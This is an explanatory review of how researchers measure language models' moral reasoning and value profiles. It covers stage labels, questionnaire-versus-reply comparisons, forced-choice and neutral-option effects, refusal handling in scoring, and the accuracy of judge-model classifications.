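In a study of models playing teachers, a model's stage label often changed with its role or language, which shouldn't happen if models have stages in the way that Kohlberg thought people do. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, gave 14 models 88 dilemmas from school and university life, such as whether to keep a student's confidence when the rules forbid it. Nine human experts, rather than a judge model, classified each written response by majority as preconventional (1), conventional (2) or post-conventional (3). The experts agreed well with one another, and each model's score is the average of these classifications.

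Nine of the models scored between 2.5 and 2.9 in both English and Chinese, and none of these changed by more than 0.13. The other five were almost entirely conventional in English but mostly post-conventional in Chinese:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.97 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.00 | 2.93 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.00 | 2.88 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.99 | 2.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.99 | 2.88 |

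Kasat and colleagues also tested DeepSeek R1, which averaged 5.33 on the six-stage scale. That score is post-conventional, whereas another English-language study classed the model as conventional. The role, dilemmas and scorers all differed between the two studies, so it is impossible to tell which of them changed the label.

The switch between languages is so abrupt that the result should be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it. DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B scored exactly 2.00 in English in all five categories of dilemma. Qwen3-235B without its reasoning mode has identical scores in English and Chinese in every category, which may be a copying error. Jiang and colleagues suggest that cultural norms in the training data explain the difference, but they did not test this.

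The instructions to the experts also tie the stage to the choice. The sample response for Stage 4 is "Rules exist to keep order, so I follow them", and the one for Stage 6 is "I act on principles of justice, even if laws oppose them". An expert who relied on these examples might give a higher stage to a teacher who bends a school rule than to one who upholds it with equally good reasoning.

A stage label can still fairly describe a model's writing. The label "mostly Stage 5 on six classic dilemmas in English, according to a judge model" means that the text usually appeals to rights and agreed principles, and rarely to punishment or approval. It does not predict what the model will recommend, since the same kind of reason can support either option. It also does not mean that the model has matured as a person does, or that its reasons produced its answers. Until researchers establish which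 choices belong to which stage for each dilemma, we have no sound basis for saying that a model reasons at a higher stage than it chooses.

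## Do questionnaires and written responses give the same value profile?

Labels such as "consequentialist" and "Stage 5" put a model in a single category. A value profile instead scores the model on several values, such as the ten Schwartz values or the five moral foundations, and might, for example, rank benevolence first and power last. If the profile describes the model and not just the test, it should be much the same whether researchers derive it from questionnaire ratings or from the text the model writes for users.

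### Ratings and replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares the value profiles from questionnaires and written responses for eight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. Each model completed the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

For the second profile, the researchers used Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, each with five ready-made replies. To find out which values the replies express, the dataset's developers had 681 people rate how similar the replies were to their own thinking and fill in the 21-item questionnaire. They tagged a reply with a value if people who scored higher on that value tended to rate the reply as more similar to their own thinking (a correlation of at least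 0.30).

Song and colleagues gave a model only the query, then calculated how likely it was to produce each of these replies word for word. This differs from both a forced choice and the coding of free text, because the model never sees a list of options and writes no new text to classify.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is a minuscule number, so researchers add logarithms instead:

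log P(reply) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

A value's score is the average of this sum over the replies tagged with it, first within each query and then across queries. These are the two rankings for Gemma 3 27B:

| Value | Rank by 40-item questionnaire | Rank by probability of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 4 |
| Universalism | 2 | 3 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 10 |
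| Security | 5 | 9 |
| Stimulation | 6.5 | 8 |
| Tradition | 6.5 | 2 |
| Achievement | 8 | 6 |
| Conformity | 9 | 7 |
| Power | 10 | 5 |

The rank correlation here is 0.26, close to the average. Across the eight models, the average correlation was ρ = 0.74 between the two questionnaires, but only 0.31 between the replies and the longer questionnaire and 0.28 between the replies and the shorter one. In a ranking of ten values, a correlation of 0.74 means that a value typically moves about two places between the lists. At 0.31 it moves about three and a half places, and between two unrelated lists it would move about four.

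For every model, the questionnaires agreed better with each other than with the replies. If the difference were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this happening for every model would be 1 in 256. The amount of disagreement varied widely, with the replies and the longer questionnaire correlating at 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B. The second figure is hard to interpret because Qwen 3 30B gave five of the ten values the highest possible rating, leaving little ranking to compare.

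The average correlation of about 0.3 also depends on how the researchers treat length. If every token has a log-probability of −2, a reply of 80 tokens scores −160 and one of 100 tokens scores −200, so the shorter reply scores higher even though its tokens are no more likely. When Song and colleagues divided the scores by length, the average correlations fell to −0.04 and −0.16. The methods give different results under both calculations, but the weak agreement in the first may come partly from the length of the replies.

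Some of the tags are probably accidental. Each reply had about 46 ratings, and with so few, a reply would reach a correlation of 0.30 with an unrelated value about 2% of the time. Over 520 replies and ten values, that would make roughly 110 of the dataset's 286 tags accidental. Accidental tags would lower the agreement for any model, however consistent its values.

The fixed replies also suit some models better than others. Song and colleagues had each model write ten replies to every query and compared their probabilities with those of the five fixed replies. In at least half of the queries, both Gemma models typically gave all of their own replies a higher probability than any of the fixed ones. The profile may therefore rank text that these models would rarely write.

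In people, questionnaire scores are weakly related to ratings of the replies. The researchers assigned tags to the replies using four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest, who gave higher ratings to replies whose tags matched their own questionnaire scores. The partial correlation was only 0.06, though it was very unlikely to be due to chance. Song and colleagues warn against comparing the size of the effect in people and models, because these participants were rating replies that they could see.

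Models' free text agrees no better with their questionnaire answers. *STONIC* (2026) tested 35 model configurations on 5,144 situations and included both the 40-item questionnaire and free responses. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report in *GYROval* that the median correlation between the two within a model was 0.04, based on 14 comparisons. This isn't fully independent support for Song and colleagues, because *STONIC* takes some of its situations from Value Portrait. Errors in classifying the free text could also lower the correlation.

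### Can a model tell what an item measures?

Questionnaire items about the same value tend to get similar ratings from a model, and some researchers have taken this as evidence of stable values. Song and colleagues measured this similarity as the share of variation in item scores that depends on which value an item belongs to. For the 40-item questionnaire, the share was 53%, compared with 23% when items were sorted into values at random. For the replies, it was about 4%, the same as with random sorting. People's ratings of the same replies grouped by value to some extent, so the dataset is not pure noise.

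One explanation is that models recognise what a questionnaire item is about and respond to the topic. The researchers gave seven models an item and the definition of a value, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if a model finds every correct match without any false ones. The average was 0.69 for the 40-item questionnaire but 0.09 for the replies. The gap is partly due to how the replies were tagged, because a reply can appeal to people who value power without mentioning power, and even a careful reader might miss the connection.

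The researchers then disguised the questionnaire items. For example, an item about following rules even when nobody is watching became a description of someone who waits at a red light at an empty intersection at 3 a.m. The share of variation explained by the values fell from 53% to 43%, but it fell in only five of the eight models, and the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The fall was clearer in a parallel test with a personality questionnaire, from 49% to 24%. Agreement between the values questionnaire and the replies rose from 0.31 to 0.42.

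This supports the explanation, but the rewriting did little to disguise the value items' purpose. The models' F1 on them fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. The rewriting also turned general statements into concrete habits, so it may have improved the agreement by making the items more like the situations in the queries, whether or not it hid their purpose.

Post-training seems to make models respond more strongly to recognisable items. In four models tested before and after post-training, the share explained by the values rose from 42% to 61% on the original items but stayed at about 45% on the disguised ones. Ratings for benevolence and universalism rose by about one point out of six on average, but the probability of the corresponding replies did not rise consistently. Post-training changed the reply profiles in similar ways across the four models, but these changes did not match those in the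 questionnaires.

### Playing a persona

If questionnaires and written responses measured the same thing, telling a model to play a certain kind of person should change both profiles in the same way. Song and colleagues told seven models to respond as someone of a given sex, age group, political leaning or level of education. They used cosine similarity to compare the changes with real differences between such groups in the European Social Survey. Cosine similarity is 1 if two sets of changes point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

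The average similarity was 0.60 for the 40-item questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies. Eight personas and ten values gave 80 changes to predict. The questionnaire scores changed in the human direction in 62 of them and the reply scores in 40, as expected by chance. However, relative to the spread of each profile, the changes in the questionnaire scores were more than three times as large as the differences between real groups.

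The survey also used a questionnaire to collect its data on people's values, which gives the models' questionnaire answers an advantage. The study did not measure whether real men and women, or young and old people, would write different replies. The persona result therefore shows that a model can reproduce how groups fill in a questionnaire, and that this does not carry over to its written replies. It can't show how far those replies are from what the people the model was imitating would write.

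### Three differences at once

Song and colleagues changed more than the format when they moved from the questionnaire to the replies. Suppose we want to know how much a model values helping friends. Its results could differ for at least three reasons:

| Contrast | On one side | On the other |
|---|---|---|
| Rating against text | The model rates a refusal to help a friend as 4 out of 5 for wrongness | The model writes a paragraph about the same refusal |
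| Abstract against concrete | The model rates how much loyalty matters in general | The model rates a man who leaves his family's business for a competitor |
| Self-description against advice | The model rates how much it resembles someone who always helps friends | The model tells a user whether to lend a friend money |

The questionnaire and the replies in Song and colleagues' study differ in all three ways, so a correlation of 0.3 can't show which difference matters most. Other studies compare measures that differ in fewer of these ways.

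### Abstract principles and concrete cases

An abstract questionnaire and a set of concrete cases can give different results even when the model writes no free text. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 68 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, and told them to answer only with numbers. The questionnaire scores accounted for less than 8% of the variation in the vignette ratings in most analyses, and about 10% at most. In an earlier study of people, the figure was between 17% and 38%. Nunes and colleagues concluded that the models behaved like hypocrites, because their abstract values did not match their judgements of particular acts.

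That conclusion goes further than the statistics support. The human figures compare people who have different values, while the model figures compare repeated runs of one model, which differ mostly by chance. If a model gave care the highest score and condemned cruelty in every run, its answers would be consistent, but neither score would vary, so one could not predict variation in the other. Claude 2.1 came close to this. When the questionnaire came first, its rating for each of the 30 items was the same in every valid run. A better test would compare many models, or check whether a model judges violations most harshly when they involve the foundations it ranks highest.

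In *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) checked case by case whether models' answers were consistent. They asked four models in Chinese whether something, such as loud shouting, was moral, and then had them choose between two actions in a scenario about it. They also asked the abstract question in negative form, such as whether not shouting loudly was moral. The table gives the share of cases with consistent answers.

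| | ChatGLM2 | Ernie | Gemini Pro | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract judgement and choice in a scenario | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Two wordings of the abstract question | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Moving from the abstract question to a scenario produced only slightly more inconsistency than rewording the abstract question. Much of the apparent conflict between principles and cases in these older models may be due to unreliable answers.

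### A rating and an explanation of the same act

Studies that collect a rating and an explanation for the same vignette change only the response format. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025), 21 models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated 116 vignettes. The models generally judged violations of care, fairness and liberty (a sixth foundation in this set) more harshly than a sample of Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity) more leniently.

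The models could add a comment after each rating, and Kirgis measured how close the comment's wording was to the vocabulary of each foundation. The differences between developers looked broadly similar in the ratings and the comments. For example, xAI's models used less language about care and fairness than those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is the best sign so far that ratings and text can agree, but it comes from comparing charts, not from a correlation. It also concerns differences between models, so it doesn't show that any particular comment matched its rating.

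Before comparing a model's explanations with its ratings, researchers need to know whether the explanations stay consistent from one hour or day to the next. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues set out to test this in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*. They gave six models, including GPT-4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, the same 90 vignettes five times within five hours, in a different order each time. Each model rated every act and justified the rating in one sentence.

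The ratings were fairly stable. The intraclass correlation, which measures how well one round of ratings matches another, ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4. Some foundations were much less stable than others. Gemini's ratings had a correlation of 0.60 for sanctity but only 0.05 for loyalty, so its loyalty score in one round would be almost no help in predicting its score in the next.

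For the explanations, Oliver and colleagues instead reported how often a classifier assigned the explanation to the foundation that the vignette was written to test. This match rate ranged from 62% to 76% across models. A model could reach 70% in every round and still explain the same act differently each time, so the stability of the explanations remains unknown. The match rates are also probably too high, because the researchers used the intended foundation to decide which of the classifier's early labels to keep.

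The classifier often placed an explanation under a different foundation from the rating it came with. The two matched 69% to 90% of the time for care vignettes, but 33% to 58% for loyalty and 22% to 40% for sanctity. For example, a model may call it wrong to leave the family business but write only about the harm to the parents, which is a matter of care. Some mismatches, however, will come from sentences too vague for the classifier to place.

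### Models that classify themselves

Researchers can also ask a model for its moral category instead of scoring its responses. In a study by Neuman and colleagues, eight models placed most of their own decisions at Stages 5 and 6. The models also ranked the five moral foundations, and five of them gave the same order: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity. The other three each swapped one neighbouring pair, but all eight put purity last.

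The vignette ratings suggest a different order at the bottom of the ranking. In Oliver and colleagues' study, the models judged loyalty violations least severely and sanctity violations significantly more severely. The sanctity vignettes may just describe more shocking acts, but Kirgis allowed for this by subtracting the average human rating, and models still fell furthest below people on loyalty. The three studies used different models, so the comparison is loose.

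Neuman and colleagues' dilemmas are harder to compare with the self-rankings, because a ranking of foundations rarely implies a particular decision. Seven of the eight models would divert the trolley to save five people, and Mistral declined to choose. Only Gemini would also push the man off the footbridge. The six that refused gave reasons such as minimising harm in the first case and the wrongness of intentional killing in the second. In another dilemma, a lifeboat has room for only eight of its nine occupants. Seven models left behind either an elderly grandmother or an artist, mostly because that person seemed less useful for survival. Someone who ranks care first and fairness second could either defend or condemn that choice.

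Models also tend to describe themselves in similar ways. At the end of each round, Oliver and colleagues told the models that their answers had revealed coherent moral patterns, and asked them to summarise their religious outlook, politics and personality. Of 30 responses about religion, 24 amounted to secular humanism, and 21 of the 30 about politics were progressive. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that what models say about themselves is generic. It asks more specific questions, such as how many times in 100 similar situations the model would take a certain action, so that researchers can compare the answer with a count of what the model does. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a mismatch between self-reports and behaviour in separate tasks.

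Questions about the self may not apply to a language model. The Portrait Values Questionnaire, for example, includes items about getting rich and avoiding illness, but a program has no money or body. In Song and colleagues' study, Qwen 2.5 7B averaged between 1.0 and 2.7 out of 6 on all ten values, which puts nearly every description close to "not like me". The model may have been answering as a machine would, or it may tend to pick low ratings. Either way, the low scores would not mean that its advice to users ignores health or money.

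None of these studies isolates the difference between self-description and advice. Researchers could test this by describing a friend who needs a loan and having a model rate, on the same scale, how likely it would be to lend the money and how strongly it would advise the user to lend it. The format and situation would then be the same, so any consistent difference between the ratings would come from whether the model or the user was making the decision.

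## How much does an answer depend on the options offered?

Suppose three models must say in one word whether honesty or kindness matters more. One favours honesty in almost any situation, another treats the two as equal, and the third's view depends on details the question leaves out. Because the forced choice offers no way to express indifference or uncertainty, all three may reply "honesty", and answer scoring then counts their replies as equal evidence.

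Asking the question repeatedly does little to distinguish a model that is indifferent between the options from one whose answer depends on the situation, because both may split their answers evenly. Many researchers also turn off most of the randomness in a model's output, and a model that gives "honesty" a probability of 51% will then reply "honesty" nearly every time.

### Early attempts to measure the problem

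Scherrer and colleagues used three wordings, each requiring a different kind of reply. The model had to answer "A" or "B", repeat its preferred action word for word, or say yes or no when asked whether it preferred one action to the other. Some models declined to choose, so the researchers added an instruction not to start answers with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot".

They also measured how consistent each model was across all six forms of a question, counting both orders of the actions:

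consistency = 1 − average of D over the six forms

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the choice probabilities for one form are from the average over all six. Suppose two models each pick an action half the time overall. If one model's choice depends entirely on the form, so that it always picks the action in three forms and never in the other three, D is 1 for every form and its consistency is 0. If the other picks it half the time in every form, D is 0 and its consistency is 1.

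Most of the 28 models were uncertain on the hard scenarios, though a few, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clear preferences. Even on the easy scenarios, three small OpenAI models gave confident answers that changed with the form of the question. Most models were less certain with the yes-or-no comparison than with the other two wordings.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which has no neutral option, but did not tell them to pick an answer. Even the model that picked an answer most often failed to do so about a quarter of the time, and four models never picked one. In a sample of 100 responses that didn't pick an answer, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only six were refusals.

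The researchers then had two models take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. On roughly one statement in three, the model mostly agreed when it picked from a list and mostly disagreed when it wrote free text. No statement showed the opposite change. Both formats required the model to take a side, so neutrality alone can't explain the difference.

### Stated values and choices in dilemmas

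*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and care, to see how neutral options affect the match between stated and revealed preferences. Stated preferences are the values a model endorses in the abstract, and revealed preferences are those implied by its choices in concrete cases.

To measure stated preferences, the researchers had the models choose which of two values should take priority, then ranked the values by how often each one won. To measure revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas from a dataset called AIRiskDilemmas, in which an AI system has to choose between two actions, such as reporting a lie or letting it continue to save a life. Each action is labeled with the values that support it, and choosing an action counts as a win for those values over the ones behind the other action. The researchers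 turned the wins and losses into a ranking with Elo ratings, which are best known from chess.

In the forced version, the model had to pick one of the two values or actions. In the open version, it could also answer that they were equal or that it depends. Mahajan and colleagues left these neutral answers out of the rankings, then calculated the rank correlation between stated and revealed preferences under three combinations:

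| Stated preferences | Choices in dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Open | Forced | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Open | Open | Near zero or negative for many models |

When the stated questions were open, between 48% and 100% of a model's answers were neutral. Mahajan and colleagues argue that dropping these neutral answers removes weak preferences that a forced choice would have counted in full. The higher correlation also supports the forced answers in the dilemmas, because those answers largely followed priorities the model had expressed when it could have stayed neutral.

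The neutral options may not explain the whole rise. The forced condition reproduced an earlier protocol with more varied wording, so the phrasing of the questions may have changed too. The neutral answers were also always options C and D, so a model that tends to pick late options would have looked undecided.

The options offered also affected which models looked consistent. Among 16 models with a published capability score, higher capability correlated with a closer match between stated values and forced choices when the questions about stated values were open (ρ = 0.58), but not when those questions were forced (ρ = −0.2).

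Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own stated ranking in its instructions and telling it to follow that order in the dilemmas. This often lowered the correlation, and consistently did for the Claude models.

### Why the correlation disappeared

Many models gave mostly neutral answers once the dilemmas were open too, which left few decisions from which to build a ranking. Imagine 100 dilemmas in which truthfulness conflicts with care:

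| | Favours truthfulness | Favours care | Neutral | Truthfulness's share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | 60 | 40 | – | 60% |
| Open | 4 | 6 | 90 | 40% |

Truthfulness ranks above care in the first row and below it in the second, but the second ranking is based on only ten answers. If the model favours truthfulness over care 60% of the time, care has a less than 2% chance of winning a majority of 100 decisions, but about a 17% chance of winning a majority of ten. Errors like this across 16 values can put a ranking in the wrong order.

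Random errors push a correlation towards zero, and some negative values will then occur by chance. For two unrelated rankings of 16 values, the standard deviation of the correlation is about 0.26, so a correlation of −0.3 would not be unusual. The remaining dilemmas may also be unrepresentative. If a model decides only when lives are at stake, its ranking will describe its choices in emergencies rather than its choices in general. Mahajan and colleagues' correlations don't distinguish between these two explanations.

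A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that a model acts against its stated values. In the invented example, the ranking discards the 90 neutral answers, which are the most informative result. Counting each of them as half a win for each value would give truthfulness 49%, which accurately reflects a near tie.

Adding a neutral option can also overturn a finding about a model's preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) re-examined a study that made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. The study's main findings did not replicate when the options included indifference.

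### Adding something better than "depends"

A person who rejects both options in a dilemma may have a third in mind. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two actions to each of 307 dilemmas, a compromise and an alternative that changed the terms of the conflict. People picked one of the new actions about 60% of the time. The 15 models tested did so 41% of the time when humans had written the new actions and 82% when GPT-5 had. The two sets covered different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap.

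The extra actions also changed the values that the choices implied. In dilemmas based on film plots, the share of values classed as freedom fell by 7.1 percentage points for GPT-5 but only 0.8 points for people, while the share classed as wisdom rose for both. GPT-5's value profile would therefore have given freedom more weight if it were based on the two-option version, although the underlying conflicts were the same.

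### Order, labels and the word "yes"

Forced choices can also reflect habits unrelated to values. Oh and Demberg found that an earlier dataset of self-driving-car dilemmas always put passengers under one label and pedestrians under the other. A model that always picked "Case 1" would therefore seem to have an absolute preference for one group. Some models come close. One version of OLMo picked "Case 2" in 99% of dilemmas, even after the researchers balanced the dataset.

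*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents each pair of moral violations in both orders to guard against models favouring an option because of its position. This bias is smaller in many recent models but has not disappeared. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports mostly small order effects, except in GPT-5 mini. That model favoured the last-listed option by up to 23 percentage points in yes-or-no questions, and the first-listed by about 16 when it restated its view openly.

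Yes-or-no questions bias models towards one of the two words. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* measures this bias in ten frontier models on 20 dilemmas, using paired questions about approving and opposing an action. Suppose a model supports sacrificing one person to save several in 80% of responses when "yes" means support, but in 30% when "no" means support. The first question alone makes the model look firmly utilitarian, but the average is 55%, which is close to an even split.

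On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91, mostly towards the word "no" and partly towards the option printed last. Turning on reasoning reduced this by 0.70. Swapping "yes" and "no" does not reveal every bias. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on that test, but with neutral labels it favoured affirmative verdicts, whichever label stood for them.

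These biases were largest when a model was nearly undecided and nearly vanished when it had a strong preference. Forced choices are therefore least reliable when a neutral option would be most useful.

Graded scales also affect the answers. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models supported 74.5% of value statements when they answered on a continuous scale but 60.7% when they had to answer yes or no. When Khan and colleagues reversed a survey's answer scale, or asked for the words of an answer instead of its number, the models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human survey data.

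Such changes may affect the ranking of models less than their scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models two-option scenarios about cultural values and found that the models' ranking held across roles, topics, languages and levels of randomness, even when scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. A stable ranking helps show which of two models leans further towards a value. It is less useful for assigning a moral category, because a score that falls from 0.6 to 0.4 crosses the midpoint even if every other model's score falls with it.

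### When a model declines to answer

Researchers who score only the probabilities of the answer letters can miss a refusal. For example, a model might begin its answer with "I" 96% of the time, as in "I cannot choose", with "A" 3% of the time and with "B" 1% of the time. Counting only the two letters would give A a 75% share, although the model almost always declines. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented the written answers of chat models, and warned about topics where refusals are likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) documents the same kind of mismatch.

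Other studies read the full answer but try to prevent a refusal, and this pressure can change which answer a model gives. *OMIT the Action* (2026) instructs the model not to "refuse, abstain, or hedge". *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used a standard follow-up asking for a choice whenever ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet declined. Oh and Demberg tried the instruction "Never ever start your response with 'I'", which changed most of Llama 2 7B's valid answers but only 12% of Llama 3.1 70B's when the options had their original labels.

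What researchers do with refusals also affects the score. If a model picks A in 30 dilemmas, picks B in 10 and declines 60, all of these results are possible:

| Treatment of the 60 refusals | Share for A |
|---|---|
| Discard them, as Oh and Demberg did | 30/40 = 75% |
| Count each as half a choice for A | (30 + 30)/100 = 60% |
| Ask again, and 20 of the 60 become A | (30 + 20)/100 = 50% |

Scherrer and colleagues combined the first two methods. They discarded invalid answers, but recorded a probability of 0.5 if a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question. A model that refused every time therefore got the same score as one that chose each option half the time.

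### The case for forcing a choice

Researchers need trade-offs to see which values a model puts first. If a model rates both honesty and kindness 5 out of 5, the ratings don't show what it would recommend when the truth would hurt someone. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge this argument, even though their results show how much forced choices can distort. Some real decisions are also forced. A car with failed brakes will hit someone even if its software makes no choice, and an adviser who always says "it depends" may be avoiding the question.

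Offering "it depends" as an option may also encourage models to choose it. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, models stated their decisions in free text, without answer codes, and took a side in 97.5% of responses. Their decisions also closely matched the stances that the researchers had calculated from graded ratings (median r = 0.87). This contrasts with Mahajan and colleagues' results, though the two studies used different models and dilemmas.

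The dilemma itself creates the trade-off, so researchers can keep the conflict between honesty and kindness and still let a model call it a tie. The most informative design presents each dilemma both with and without a neutral option. The forced answers give an order of priority, and the open ones indicate which parts of that order reflect a preference the model would express without being forced to choose.

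### What to disclose with a score

Researchers who report answer scores should give the exact prompt, including any instruction not to refuse, and list the options and the orders used. They should state whether they read the written answer or only the first token, and whether the model reasoned first. They should also report how many answers were neutral, refused or invalid, how they handled those answers, and how many decisions each score is based on. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing other wordings and limiting claims to the setting tested.

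"The model is 75% utilitarian" would then become something like "In 100 dilemmas, each shown in both orders, the model chose to save the larger group in 30 and the smaller group in 10, and declined to choose in 60. When we told it to pick one, it saved the larger group in 50."

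## How reliably can a written justification be classified?

Free text lets a model hedge, combine considerations or reject both options, so scoring justifications avoids some of the distortions of a forced choice. But a person or program must then sort the text into categories, which is difficult.

### From text to score

Researchers begin with a set of categories, which they can take from an existing theory, such as Kohlberg's stages, or build from the responses. Samway and colleagues drew up their list of 16 reasons after reading roughly 100 responses from various models.

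Next they have to separate the reasons in each text. Samway and colleagues left this to their judge model, which found an average of 1.72 reasons per response.

Human coders, word lists or a judge model can assign the labels. Human coders are slow. Word lists are easy to apply and give the same result every time, but they don't account for how a sentence uses a word. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* includes a count of refusal phrases meant to measure how cautious a model is. People tended to rate models with more of these phrases as less cautious (r = −0.42), so the count failed as a measure of caution. A judge model can take context into account, but researchers have to check its labels against people's.

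The last step is to combine the labels into a score, and the rule for doing this can decide the category. Suppose a judge lists one consequentialist reason followed by two deontological ones. Samway and colleagues compared several weighting rules, which would give this response very different scores:

| Weighting rule | Consequentialist minus deontological share |
|---|---|
| Every reason counts equally | −0.33 |
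| The first reason gets half the weight and the others share the rest | 0 |
| Weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 (the rule they chose) | +0.09 |
| Only the first reason counts | +1 |

### Precision, recall and kappa

To check a judge, researchers have people label a sample of the same texts. Here is an invented sample of 200 reasons:

| People's label | Judge: consequentialist | Judge: deontological | Total |
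|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Deontological | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 115 | 85 | 200 |

Precision is the share of the judge's consequentialist labels that match people's, which is 95/115, or 0.83. Recall is the share of people's consequentialist reasons that the judge finds, which is 95/100, or 0.95. F1 combines the two and is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.88

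Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. The judge and the people agree on 175 of the 200 reasons, or 87.5%. If the judge had handed out its 115 consequentialist labels at random, it would still have agreed with people on half of the reasons. Kappa is therefore:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.875 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

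Kappa is most useful when one label is rare. If 95% of texts never mention power, a judge that always answers "absent" agrees with people 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

### What researchers have checked

Samway and colleagues had two graduate students in machine learning label some of the reasoning in their trolley study. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an F1 of 0.82, which is respectable for 16 labels. But one student labelled 64 responses and the other only eight, so the kappa of 0.81 between them is based on eight responses. All the labelled texts came from two of the study's dozens of models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and all were reasoning written before the decision.

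An F1 over 16 labels also doesn't show how accurate the final score is. If the judge confuses equality with random choice, its F1 falls but the score doesn't change, because both count as deontological. The score's accuracy depends on how often the judge mistakes a deontological reason for a consequentialist one or the reverse, which Samway and colleagues don't report.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) used a two-stage judge to find Schwartz values in models' advice and reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini identified which values were present, then GPT-4.1 classified the text as encouraging, discouraging or only discussing each one. On 240 examples, the judge's kappa with human labels was about 0.62. Two people had a kappa of 0.75 with each other on which values were present, and 0.81 when they also labelled the stance. The judge is usable, but it agrees with people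 less than they agree with each other.

The check in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* used three models as judges, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3, and no people. The judges assigned average moral stages of 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35, respectively. Similar averages don't show that the judges agreed on individual responses. If one judge put half the responses at Stage 5 and the rest at Stage 6, and another did the reverse, both would average 5.5 but they would disagree on every response.

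### How a good judge can shift a category

The invented judge has a higher F1 than the one in the trolley study and a higher kappa than the one for Schwartz values, but it would still give a misleading score. Half of the 200 reasons are consequentialist, but the judge labels 115 of them, or 57.5%, that way. The gap between the consequentialist share and the remaining share is therefore 0.575 − 0.425 = +0.15, when the true gap is 0. That error is nearly as large as the difference of 0.178 that Samway and colleagues found between reasoning before the decision and explanation after it.

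The bias arises because the judge mislabels 20% of deontological reasons but only 5% of consequentialist ones. If researchers know those rates, they can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. Applied to the invented judge, it subtracts the rate at which deontological reasons turn up as consequentialist, then divides by the sum of the two recall rates minus 1:

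true share = (0.575 − 0.20) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5

This judge labels too many reasons as consequentialist when the true share of such reasons is below 80%, and too few when it is above 80%.

If the two recall rates add up to 1, the judge's labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero. The formula is also unreliable when the human check is small. Sixty-four responses with an average of 1.72 reasons each would contain about 110 reasons. If 55 of them were deontological, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The corrected gap is −0.17 with a recall of 69% and +0.13 with a recall of 91%, so the same data could make the model look deontological or consequentialist.

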